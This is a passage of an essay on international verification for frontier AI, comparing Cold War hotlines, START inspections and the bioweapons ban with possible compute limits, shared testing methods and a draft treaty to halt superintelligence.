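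The hotline message of 1967 was believable because Soviet forces could watch the American aircraft. Beijing couldn't check a message sent over this channel in the same way, because it can't watch an American AI agent to see whether it has really malfunctioned. Cryptographic commitments could help with this long before they could support a treaty. If companies regularly produced them for their agents' activity records, a government could later show the other side some of those records and prove that nobody had altered them since the commitments were made, though not that the records were complete.

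Washington could tell Moscow about nuclear locks because the useful knowledge was general, and this is partly true of common methods for testing AI. Two institutes can agree on how many attempts a model gets at a task, or how to report a doubtful result, without exchanging secret test questions. AI companies may also have a commercial interest in common methods, since they would rather pass one test than many. Harack and colleagues note that common rules helped aviation and shipping to grow.

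These methods lack political protection. Two senators from different parties defended the programme to secure Russia's weapons, but the Cox Report made officials afraid to call even past work with China beneficial. An American tester who shared methods with a Chinese institute today would have good reason to fear a similar political backlash. Each government would also try to write standards that suited its own companies, as states often do.

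An inspection agency for AI would have to inspect the United States and China, because nearly all frontier development happens there. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly doesn't inspect the leading powers, so *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other, as perhaps the closest precedent.

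START depended on a Soviet leader who wanted to spend less on weapons and was willing to admit inspectors. Neither Trump nor Xi has offered anything similar. AI meets part of the technical condition, because chips and large data centres can be counted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that leading AI countries could have permanent seats or extra power in an international body. That might persuade them to join, but they could then block an investigation, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

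A halt to superintelligence would require the most from countries. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its parties would not develop superintelligence and would help, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to stop other countries from developing it. The 10²⁴ limit comes from this draft, which would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find groups that small, so the treaty would depend on declarations, chip tracking, inspectors and informants.

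The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make the limits on chips useless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how a body staffed by some of the member countries might check compliance. Restricting research would give a halt the same weakness as the ban on biological weapons, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the forbidden work and leave little for an inspector to find.

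Governments might accept a ban on superintelligence if they saw little use in having it. Nixon gave up germ weapons without asking for anything in return because he thought they added little to American security. Leaders would see superintelligence the same way if they became convinced that nobody could control it. Those who think whoever builds it first could control it will want reliable proof that their rivals have stopped, and the methods that could provide that proof aren't ready.

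A halt would also need better withdrawal terms than START had. That treaty let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A country can build only a limited number of missiles in six months, but a country leaving an AI halt might still have all its chips and could start training immediately. Requiring members to shut down or dismantle some of their chips would slow a country that wanted to break out, but members would also have to give up much more to join.
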